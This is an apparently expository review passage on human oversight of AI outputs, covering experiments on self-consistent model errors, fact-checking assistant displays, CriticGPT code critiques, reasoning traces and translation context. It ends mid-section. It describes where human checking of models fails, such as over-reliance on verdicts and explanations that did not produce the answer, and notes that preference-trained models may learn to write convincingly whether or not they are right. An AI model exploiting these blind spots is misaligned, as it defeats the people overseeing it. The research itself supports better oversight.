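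The logic puzzle shows why counting answers can mislead. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The question is who has an elder brother, and the answer is Clarissa. But of the ten GPT-4 answers that the paper reproduces, eight begin by naming Keira, so a majority vote on the opening claims would choose the wrong person by eight to two. Reading the answers carefully would help more, because one that begins with Keira concludes that it is Clarissa, and several others contradict themselves.

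### How much agreement should count

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model is right 75% of the time. An evaluator who sees one answer and knows nothing else should be 75% confident in it. If the evaluator sees three answers that agree, the right confidence depends on whether the model's errors are independent.

If each answer has a separate 75% chance of being right, all three are right 42.2% of the time (0.75³) and all three are wrong 1.6% of the time (0.25³). The probability that three agreeing answers are right is therefore

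0.422 / (0.422 + 0.016) ≈ 0.96

At the other extreme, the model gives the same answer every time it sees a question, and that answer is right for 75% of questions. Three answers will then always agree, but the evaluator should still be only 75% confident.

Most models fall somewhere in between. Let s be the share of questions on which the model always repeats itself, with its answer right for a proportion p of them. On the remaining questions, each answer is right with an independent probability p. Then

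P(right, given three agree) = [sp + (1 − s)p³] / [s + (1 − s)(p³ + (1 − p)³)]

With p at 0.75, the results are:

| Share of questions on which the model repeats itself | How often three answers agree | Justified confidence when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 96% |
| Half | 72% | 82% |
| All | 100% | 75% |

The evaluator can't tell from one screen which row applies, because three identical answers look the same in every case. Gold labels on a sample of questions would help by showing how often agreeing answers are right.

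A two-to-one split is less informative than it looks. If errors are independent, the majority's answer is right with probability

p²(1 − p) / [p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)²] = p

So the evaluator should be 75% confident, the same as after reading a single answer, because the extra vote for the majority and the vote against it cancel out. In the Nobel Prize experiment, the majority was right only half the time by design, so readers who followed it gained nothing on average.

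Open-ended questions have many possible wrong answers, so independent mistakes are less likely to match by chance. Agreement is then better evidence that an answer is correct, unless the model has a habitual error. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for such errors in models' answers to trivia and science questions. For each wrong answer, they generated 15 more answers to the same question, and they called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original.

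Tan and colleagues compared nine models from 2024 with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that varied between attempts, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Showing evaluators more samples would therefore expose a smaller share of the mistakes as these models improved. The results don't show whether this pattern holds for today's much stronger systems.

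They also tested an automated detector that looks for variation between answers. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that it gives a random wrong answer a higher error score than a random right one, where 0.5 is chance. The detector scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores are almost guaranteed by definition, since self-consistent errors don't vary between answers. Human evaluators who rely only on agreement have the same difficulty detecting these errors.

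An answer from a different model may be a better check than another answer from the same model. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This result comes from a single pair of models, and Llama3.1-70B is much larger, so it may simply make fewer errors.

Disagreement between a model's answers is more conclusive than agreement. If a question has one right answer and two samples give different ones, at least one is wrong, even if the model's errors are closely related. Evaluators can use disagreement to decide what to check, but agreement alone is not a good reason to skip the check.

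### Predicting a model's ability from its answers

Evaluators often have to judge a model as well as its answers, for example by deciding from a few answers whether it can handle other questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people make this inference. Online participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such predictions about questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic.

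For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer didn't change people's predictions about the other. Vafa and colleagues therefore focused on pairs where a change was more likely. They trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would change their minds, and it estimated a 46% chance after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

They then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to test eight AI models. If y is 1 when the AI model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't, and b is the person's estimated belief that it will, the score for one prediction is

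yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

A larger α puts more weight on doubting the model when it is wrong. An α of 1 suits someone who would use the model if it had at least a 50% chance of being right, and at that setting GPT-4 had the best normalised score, 0.569. An α of 99 suits someone who needs 99% confidence, and at that setting GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But when α was 99, all eight models scored within a very narrow range, from 0.379 to 0.392, and these scores rely on BERT's approximation of people's beliefs rather than on beliefs people reported directly. The low scores are more striking than the differences between them. At this α, the score almost entirely reflects doubt about the questions that the model got wrong, so a score of about 0.38 means that the estimated chance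 of success on those questions was still roughly 60%.

People make such mistakes partly because they expect AI to find the same things difficult as humans do. In laboratory experiments, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people read too much into an AI's failures on tasks that are easy for humans and its successes on tasks that are hard for them. This can lead people to reject a useful system because of one silly mistake. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes a version of the paper's abstract that describes a similar effect with an AI that gave parenting advice. Among equally uninformative answers, those less like what a human might have said reduced users' trust and engagement more.

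People also expect an AI's performance on one task to predict its performance on others. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants continued to expect this after seeing evidence against it, and they did not fully learn the strengths and weaknesses of different AI agents. An evaluator who sees a model solve a difficult physics problem may therefore judge its legal advice too leniently.

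Vafa and colleagues showed people only one answer before each revised prediction, and they leave open how people combine several. How much several answers reveal about a model's overall accuracy depends heavily on whether they are to the same question. If a model is right on 75% of questions and always gives the same answer when a question is repeated, three answers to one question are no more informative about its overall accuracy than one. The standard error of the resulting accuracy estimate is √(0.75 × 0.25), or 43 percentage points. With one answer to each of three randomly chosen questions, it falls to 25 points. Repeated samples can show evaluators how stable an answer is, but evaluators need to see answers to different questions to estimate the model's general ability.

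## Experiments on evidence, reasoning and verdicts shown beside an output

An evaluator can see one answer with something that helps to check it, such as a quotation from a website or an AI system's verdict, instead of seeing more answers. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most detailed experiments on such displays in October 2025 and later revised the paper.

### An assistant with removable parts

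Their fact-checking assistant was a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers trained on people's written fact-checks. It examined one sentence at a time in five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for pages that supported or contradicted each claim.
3. It selected word-for-word quotations from the search results as evidence.
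4. It explained whether each claim was accurate, citing the quotations, and gave a verdict on the claim.
5. It gave a verdict on the whole sentence, which was accurate only if every claim was.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted attempts, which left about 33. The majority verdict became the assistant's verdict, and the share of attempts with that verdict became its confidence score. If the assistant judged a sentence accurate in 20 of 33 attempts, the score was 61%. Evaluators saw the reasoning from only one attempt.

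The assistant judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, more than the average unaided participant. But on the 280 sentences with a confidence score of 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues wanted to leave the high-confidence cases to the AI and give people the rest, so their main comparison of displays uses these 280 sentences.

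The researchers recruited each of the ten groups for 256 hours of rating in total. Everyone could search the web, and all but the unaided group also saw some of the assistant's work.

| Display | Search results | Quoted evidence | Reasoning | Verdict | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaided) | | | | | |
| Search results | ✓ | | | | |
| Evidence | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Reasoning | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
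| Reasoning and confidence | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Verdict | | | | ✓ | |
| Verdict and confidence | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Reasoning and verdict | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Full display | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Debate (two opposing reports) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |

### Accuracy with each display

Only the evidence display significantly improved average accuracy, from 67.3% unaided to 73.3% (p = 0.023). One caption in the paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, which would make the gain four percentage points instead of six, but 67.3% fits the detailed results better.

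Those results depend heavily on whether the assistant's verdict was right. In the table, "assistant right" means its verdict matched the gold label, even if the evaluators never saw that verdict.

| Display | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaided) | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
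| Evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Full display | No significant change | 84% | Significantly lower |
| Debate | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

The paper doesn't state the 45%, but it follows from the other figures. If the assistant is right on a share a of the sentences, and evaluators' accuracy is R on those sentences and W on the others, then

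overall accuracy = aR + (1 − a)W

Substituting 69.8% for overall accuracy, 0.605 for a and 86% for R gives a W of about 45%. Per 280 judgements, reasoning with a verdict therefore produced about 25 more correct judgements where the assistant was right and about 18 fewer where it was wrong. The net gain of seven is too small to distinguish from chance. Participants over-relied on the assistant even though they had read several warnings that it could be mistaken.

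Showing evidence helped evaluators less than showing reasoning with a verdict when the assistant was right, but it did no apparent harm when the assistant was wrong. One reason may be that the assistant can quote good evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. For example, if it finds a page with the correct opening date of a bridge but misreads it, an evaluator who sees only the page can still reach the right answer. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that sorting sentences by the final verdict hides such cases.

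They also conclude that people tend to over-rely on a verdict when it comes with reasoning or a confidence score, but not when it appears alone. The evidence that a verdict alone is different is weak. On the sentences that the assistant got wrong, a verdict with a confidence score had a regression coefficient of −0.356 (p = 0.042), only slightly stronger than the largest effect among the displays that missed significance (−0.343). There is much better evidence that reasoning and a verdict together caused harm. On those sentences, this combination reduced the odds of a correct judgement by 54% without a confidence score and by 47% with one (both p < 0.001).

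### The choice of sentences and the number of comparisons

The advantage of evidence depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Using the rates in the table, the evidence display and the display of reasoning with a verdict would give equal accuracy if

79.3a + 64.0(1 − a) = 86a + 45(1 − a)

which happens when a is about 0.74. An assistant that is right more often than that would help people more by showing its reasoning and verdict. The assistant was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences but on about 92% of the other 1,638. The calculation is rough because the same displays may have different effects on easier sentences. But Jain and colleagues did find that some other displays gave better accuracy than evidence at higher confidence levels.

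So the experiment supports showing evaluators evidence without a verdict when the assistant is unsure and people are at least as accurate as it is, but not as a general rule. Even the human advantage on these 280 sentences may be somewhat exaggerated, since the researchers chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked well on the same data.

Comparing nine displays with one unaided group also makes a chance finding more likely. If no display had any effect and the nine tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value below 0.05 about 37% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹). The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by nine, so a result needs a p-value below 0.0056. The harm from reasoning with a verdict meets that standard, but the overall gain from evidence doesn't, and neither does its gain where the assistant was right (p = 0.009). Evidence ranked first in overall accuracy, but it didn't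 differ significantly from most of the other displays, so it may not be the best of the nine.

### Debate, bonuses and time

In the debate display, evaluators saw one report arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was inaccurate. This seemed to prevent the over-reliance that a single report had caused, but it also removed the benefit of a correct report. Evaluators may have ignored both reports. The debate contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and the assistant had no training in arguing for a given side, so a better debater might give a different result.

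Jain and colleagues also tested whether a bonus would make people more careful, by doubling participants' pay for the session if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus raised unaided accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the assistant got wrong (p = 0.049), so some of the original errors probably came from a lack of effort. But it didn't reduce over-reliance on reasoning with a verdict. With the bonus, people shown evidence were 72.4% accurate overall and unaided people were 68.9% accurate, a difference that was no longer significant.

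Every display increased the time evaluators spent per sentence. There is little sign that evidence helped just because people spent longer on the task, since they spent the longest on search results alone, which barely changed their accuracy. The useful part seems to have been the selection of relevant quotations from those results. But the assistant did not save time, which matters if the alternative is to pay for a second unaided judgement.

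### The same task with practised evaluators

In a later wave, people judged all 1,918 sentences, either unaided or with one of three displays. Anyone from the earlier waves could take part. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, unaided accuracy was 74.1%, up from 67.3%. Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference, and neither did showing reasoning with a verdict. The full display, which included the confidence score, reduced accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

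Practice is a plausible explanation. Unaided accuracy rose by 6.8 points, slightly more than the six points that evidence had added before. Evaluators who have become good at searching will often find the assistant's sources themselves, so the quotations add little information. A wrong verdict can still mislead them, and the more accurate they are on their own, the more accuracy they lose by adopting the assistant's verdicts. For example, if practised evaluators adopted the assistant's verdict on a random 30% of the sentences, their accuracy would fall from 74.1% to 70.0%, because the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time.

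However, other things changed besides practice. People who return for more sessions may be better at the task than those who don't. Participants could also join several of the later experiments, so some of the unaided group may have learned from the assistant in another condition. The earlier comparison used 611 sentences, all with confidence scores of 75% or less, while the later wave used the full range, on which the assistant was usually right. Participants in the later wave may have come to trust the assistant and then followed it on the hard sentences, where it was less reliable.

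The displays made little difference to the accuracy of the combined system of people and AI. When the AI handled the cases it was confident about and a majority vote of people decided the other 280, overall accuracy in the later wave was 90.3% with unaided people, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the full display. The AI alone achieved 87.7%. Most of the improvement over the AI alone therefore came from choosing which sentences people should judge.

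These figures come from an assistant built on a 2024 model, which checked answers from late 2023 and early 2024. A current assistant would probably make fewer mistakes, which could make its verdicts more useful on average but also give evaluators less practice at catching the remaining ones.

### Evidence that people can open

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) let people decide whether to open the evidence, whereas the other fact-checking experiments either displayed it or left it out. The 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a language model's verdict, a certainty figure and two closed boxes of evidence. They chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain, and a third saw only a restatement of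 the verdict and certainty.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, reports the same experiment and includes data on participants' confidence in their decisions. The table combines the two accounts.

| Measure | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
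| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Confidence when the AI was right (1–7) | 5.81 | 5.80 | 5.86 |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong (1–7) | 5.59 | 5.76 | 5.70 |

The explanations did not significantly affect how often people used right or wrong verdicts, but they made people less likely to open all the evidence. This suggests that people treated an explanation as a partial substitute for the documents. Some participants described the explanations as summaries.

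Warren and colleagues infer that explanations need not cause over-reliance when evidence is easily available. Jain and colleagues' participants over-relied on reasoning with a verdict even though the quotations were on the same screen. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments made different comparisons. All three of Warren and colleagues' groups saw a verdict, so their experiment tests whether an explanation adds to the verdict's influence, whereas Jain and colleagues compared the whole package with no assistance. Warren and colleagues also had no group without evidence, so their results can't show how much the documents improved decisions.

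Making evidence easy to open seems to lead more people to open it. Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, while Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people clicked on links to sources only 10 to 28 per cent of the time. The time limit of five minutes per claim and the instruction to assess the AI's verdict, which ordinary users don't receive, may also have encouraged participants to read the documents.

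*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that the type of explanation had no significant effect on confidence, unlike the psychology experiments in which judges became more confident as they received more information. This may be because every participant could read the same documents, so an explanation added little new information. Confidence was only slightly higher when the AI was right than when it was wrong, so it would have given a supervisor little help in finding bad decisions. Jain and colleagues also asked evaluators to rate their confidence on a four-point scale but left the ratings out of their analysis, so their experiments don't show how the displays affected calibration.

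### Confidence scores

A confidence score can help an evaluator only if it tends to be higher when the AI is right. In Jain and colleagues' comparison, the scores for all 280 sentences were between 50% and 62%, so they could do little to help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. At most, they could make people more careful with every verdict. The experiment is therefore a weak test of well-calibrated scores that span the full range.

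Warren and colleagues used a wider range of certainty scores, but deliberately balanced right and wrong verdicts across high and low certainty, so a high score was no more likely to accompany a right verdict. People still used the AI's verdict more often when certainty was high (62.6%) than when it was low (46.5%), and they were more confident in their decisions when it was high. This shows that certainty scores influence people, but it does not show that the scores improve judgement.

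Readers could easily mistake these figures for the probability that a verdict is right. In one example, the AI judged a claim about windmills to be false, with 31% certainty. If 31% were that probability, "true" would have been the better answer, since there were only two options. The researchers had calculated certainty from entropy, a measure of how evenly a model divides its probability between the options, but a reader couldn't tell that from the number alone.

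More informative scores can help users judge a model's answers. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) tested two scores for the quality of explanations from a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. One score measured whether an explanation was faithful to the image, and the other whether it supported the chosen answer over the alternatives. Multiplying the two scores gave the best results on one set of questions, raising users' accuracy by 11.1% and reducing over-reliance by 15.4%. Either score alone reduced over-reliance by only about 2% to 4%. The combined score also reduced under-reliance by 5.3%, so it did more than make users generally suspicious. A second set of questions showed similar trends.

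The important difference may be what each score measures. Jain and colleagues' score measured how often the assistant repeated its verdict, and a model can repeat a mistake. A score that compares an explanation with the image uses other information, so it may reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

### A model's workings

Designers can also show how a model reached its output. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) separately varied whether people could see a model's internal calculation and how many features, or inputs, the model used. People often combine these two things under the word "interpretability". The researchers then measured whether people could predict the model's output, how closely they followed it, and whether they noticed the model's mistakes.

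People who could see the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow it more closely. Seeing the workings also made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. An evaluator may understand a system better and still be worse at checking it, and researchers won't detect this if they only ask people whether they understand the system.

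A language model's written reasoning differs from the workings of a simple formula, which are the actual calculation and which a person can repeat. Jain and colleagues' assistant reached its verdict by a majority vote of about 33 attempts, but evaluators read the reasoning from only one. That reasoning supported the verdict but did not fully explain how the assistant reached it.

Some information about an AI's approach may still help people find errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that encourage people to think critically about an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft that follows. People were most accurate at recognising whether the output contained errors when they saw the plan's assumptions. Adding "what if" questions to the assumptions lowered accuracy, and the questions alone gave the lowest accuracy, below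 no prompt. Most of these differences weren't statistically significant, so the order is uncertain, but there was no sign that adding the questions to the assumptions helped.

### AI critiques of code

An AI can also look for faults in the output instead of supporting a verdict. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) argues that this should work because checking a reported bug is easier than finding one. A critique should therefore let people supervise work that they couldn't fully check alone. But the report may be false, and someone who couldn't find a real bug may also be unable to tell that a reported one doesn't exist.

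*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. To create known errors, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described them. The same contractors then compared critiques of the altered code, four at a time, and rated whether each critique caught the known bug and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. Raters agreed more about critiques when they could see a description of the known bug.

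CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided, typically for about 50 minutes per example. But the models also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints. The contractors made fewer comments, and some didn't know the programming libraries involved.

Longer critiques tended to be better at catching bugs and worse at avoiding false ones. Suppose a program has four bugs. A critique with four comments that identifies three of them has found 75% of the bugs, and 75% of its comments are correct. A critique with ten comments that identifies all four has found every bug, but 60% of its comments are wrong. CriticGPT's operators could choose between such critiques by selecting the one with the highest value of

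predicted quality + c × number of highlighted passages

where a larger c favours longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training a model. A missed bug rewards bad code, while a false report can make an evaluator reject good code.

Contractors also wrote critiques by editing a draft made up of CriticGPT's comments. These critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unaided people. The contractors often deleted the AI's comments but less often added their own. So they mainly filtered the AI's list, which reduces false reports but does little about bugs missing from it.

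CriticGPT examined answers in ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". When a second person reviewed an answer with a critique reporting a problem, they found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This difference overstates how much the critiques helped, partly because people saw them only for answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Critiques may also have persuaded some people to lower a rating unnecessarily. Separating these effects would require people to review the same selected answers with and without the critique.

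In some later work, people judge the critique itself. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people judged a small model's answers to maths questions from China's university entrance exam and were right 53.1% of the time, compared with 46.1% for the model's original answers. When people judged the model's critiques of answers, their accuracy rose to 56.3%, only about four more correct judgements in every 128. In the maths task with a larger model, average confidence rose from 2.19 to 3.63 as people judged higher levels of critique. Confidence may have risen faster than accuracy, as it did for Oskamp's judges.

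### Reviewers who start from an AI review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed code under three conditions: without help, starting from an incomplete review by ChatGPT, or starting from an ideal review that identified all the important issues. With ChatGPT's review, they found significantly more low-severity issues but not more serious ones. Their confidence was about the same in all three conditions.

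The reason seems to be where the reviewers looked. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) reports that the AI's comments led them to concentrate on the places it had marked and overlook problems elsewhere. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) adds that the AI reviews didn't save time. With only 29 developers, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement in finding serious bugs. Still, this focus on marked places fits McAleese and colleagues' finding that people more often removed comments than added them.

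The two studies differ on whether AI critiques improve human reviews overall, perhaps because they used different tasks. McAleese and colleagues used short pieces of code and a model trained specifically to find bugs. An evaluator can read a short program in full even after the AI has pointed to one line, but in a large code change they may read only the marked lines carefully.

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) studied a company where 238 people had access to an AI reviewer, and developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved. Most of those surveyed noticed a minor improvement in code quality. They also reported faulty and irrelevant comments, and code changes took longer to complete. A resolved comment may still be wrong, since a developer may make a harmless change just to clear it. The company had no gold labels for its bugs, so we can't tell from the resolution rate how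 many real problems the AI found or how many it led reviewers to miss.

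## Experiments on how much of an output and its context is shown

A designer can also give evaluators more to read without adding an assistant or a second output, by showing an answer with a longer explanation or the model's reasoning, or by showing a sentence within its document. Evaluators can judge a long text either as a whole or clause by clause.

### Longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether longer explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the second experiment, 179 people each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

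Each answer appeared in one of nine styles, which combined three lengths with three levels of expressed confidence. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Every question appeared about equally often in every style, so question difficulty can't explain the differences between styles.

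People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. But long explanations, which ran to as many as a hundred words, didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by AUROC (where 0.5 is chance), as Tan and colleagues did for their automated detector. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, when people had only their own knowledge to go on. The data were about four times as likely if there was no real difference between the two as if there was one.

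The long explanations contained more reasons as well as more words, so it is unclear which raised confidence. The researchers told participants in the trivia task not to look anything up, but an evaluator who can search might get more from a long explanation by checking its claims.

Expressed confidence helped when it matched the model's internal confidence. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. In the first experiment, a separate group of 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Steyvers and colleagues then reanalysed only those judgements from the second experiment in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's calibration and discrimination were both better than with ordinary explanations. This is a simulation,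 because no participant saw consistently matched wording, but it suggests that one informative phrase can help more than a paragraph of reasons.

Even then, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Recognising a doubtful answer is enough to flag it but not to correct it.

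### Detail that exposes an error

Suppose a chatbot wrongly says that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923. A paragraph about the height of the arch and the number of rivets would make the answer look thorough without helping anyone check the date. A sentence saying that construction began in 1923 would expose the mistake, because a bridge that size takes years to build.

Useful detail should raise confidence in right answers more than in wrong ones. Detail that only looks thorough raises both equally. If it adds the same amount d to every stated probability, people are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their Brier score changes by

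d² + 2d(average confidence − accuracy)

If an evaluator is already overconfident by 10 percentage points, another 5 points of confidence worsens their score by 0.0125. The same increase improves the score of an evaluator who is underconfident by 10 points by 0.0075, even though they spot no more errors. So when longer answers make evaluators more confident, their calibration can improve by luck.

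Training models on people's preferences may make the problem worse. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people prefer long, detailed explanations, and that models trained on those preferences therefore learn to write convincingly whether or not they are right.

### Visible reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before their answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice errors in such reasoning. Each of 800 crowdworkers saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers either left the reasoning intact or introduced an error by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error,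 how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

| Reasoning shown | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Skipped step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People reported errors in clean reasoning 15.5% of the time, so the fairest measure is the increase over that rate. A skipped step raised reports by only 24 percentage points, compared with 54 for a contradiction and 51 for an invented detail. Readers can see a contradiction on the page, but to notice a skipped step they have to work out what should have been there. This is a serious weakness because Park and colleagues found that skipped steps were also the most common error in six models' ordinary reasoning.

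Agreement with the verdict and trust were closely correlated (0.82), and people who agreed reported fewer errors. Contradictions and invented details clearly reduced trust, so Park and colleagues go too far in concluding that people often base their trust on whether they like the verdict, regardless of flaws in the reasoning. The correlation also can't show whether people who agree stop looking for errors or people who find an error stop agreeing. Participants answered the question about errors first, which could have influenced their later answers.

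The evidence on tone is better because the researchers assigned tone at random. Confident wording reduced the odds of an error report by about 39%, but it had no detectable effect on agreement or trust. Asking people only how much they trusted the system would not have revealed this reduction. Some of the reports that confident wording prevented may have been false alarms about reasoning without errors, so the 39% doesn't measure missed errors alone.

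Every participant saw some reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether hiding it would have been better. The closest comparison comes from Steyvers and colleagues, who showed people the same answers with no explanation, a short one or a long one. More explanation increased people's confidence but didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

Real traces can be much longer than the explanations in these experiments. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of how people diagnose reasoning errors, complained that traces were long, repetitive and hard to follow when the model corrected itself. Some checked the initial plan, others went to the key results, and one looked for errors where the model repeated itself. Evaluators who read different parts will find different errors, so they may disagree even if each of them correctly checks what they read.

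A summary would save time, but it could remove the repetition and self-correction that help some readers find problems. The wording of the request for a shorter text matters too. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) includes one prompt for a summary of a trace in under 100 words and another for an explanation of it. The explanation prompt includes the statement that the model answered correctly, which may make the explanation less likely to mention doubts.

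An experiment would have to record time, understanding and error detection separately to show whether a summary is worth the detail it omits. *ReTrace* (2025), which compares three displays of reasoning traces, has a suitable design. Participants identify the step at which the model became confident, point out redundant steps and judge whether the final answer is correct, while the interface records their time. A display that improves understanding but not judgements of the final answer would be pleasant to use but no better for evaluation.

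### Reasoning that did not produce the answer

A written explanation may have had no part in producing the answer. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, software first identified the option the model gave the highest probability. The model then explained that option in response to a second prompt.

In one of the physics questions, a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it. Asked what the two carts have in common immediately afterwards, GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. But one of its short explanations was that velocity is conserved in collisions, which is false because the moving cart slows down. An evaluator who noticed the error might reject the correct answer, and one who accepted the explanation would learn something false about physics.

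Reasoning written before an answer can be misleading too, since the model may not use those steps to reach its answer. Park and colleagues describe earlier research that tests for this by changing an important step in the reasoning. If the model still gives the same answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. Evaluators who only read the reasoning can check whether each step is true and whether the conclusion follows, but not whether the model used those steps. If users will see only the answer, an error in the reasoning is a reason to check the answer but doesn't prove it wrong.

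### Errors hidden by a single sentence

Even a careful evaluator can't detect some errors from a single sentence. For example, "Il était déchiré" is a good French translation of "It was torn" by itself. But if the previous sentence is "The letter arrived", the translation should be "Elle était déchirée", because the French word for letter is feminine.

Evaluators also need context to judge whether a translation is consistent. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, describe a six-sentence Chinese news article about an app. A professional translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. A machine translation called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", so a reader of the whole article might think it describes three apps. Someone who reads the Chinese can see from one sentence that "Twitter" is wrong, but "WeChat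 Move" looks like a reasonable name until the article uses another one.

Läubli and colleagues tested the effect of such context after other researchers had claimed that machine translation of Chinese news matched professional work. They asked professional translators to compare machine and human translations of either single sentences in random order or whole documents. One group saw the Chinese source and judged which version expressed its meaning better. Another saw only the English versions and judged which was better English. The table shows how often the translators preferred the human version, excluding ties.

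| Question | Single sentences | Whole documents |
|---|---|---|
| Which conveys the meaning better? | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Which is better English? | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

When translators judged meaning, their preference for the human version was statistically significant only with whole documents. The rise from 46% to 58% would have a p-value of about 0.01 if every choice were independent, but several translators judged the same documents, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. The smaller rise for English quality could easily be due to chance.

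The results also reflect the state of machine translation in 2018. The system tested translated one sentence at a time, so it could not keep a name consistent across an article, whereas a current language model can read the whole article first. Läubli and colleagues also assumed that the professional's translation was better, which is no longer safe to assume. The reason for showing context still holds, because a system that uses context can still make mistakes that evaluators can only see in context.

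*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) adds that isolated sentences may be good enough for evaluating poor systems. A poor translation usually has plenty of errors visible within a single sentence. As those errors become rarer, errors visible only across sentences matter more to the ranking.

### What context does to scores

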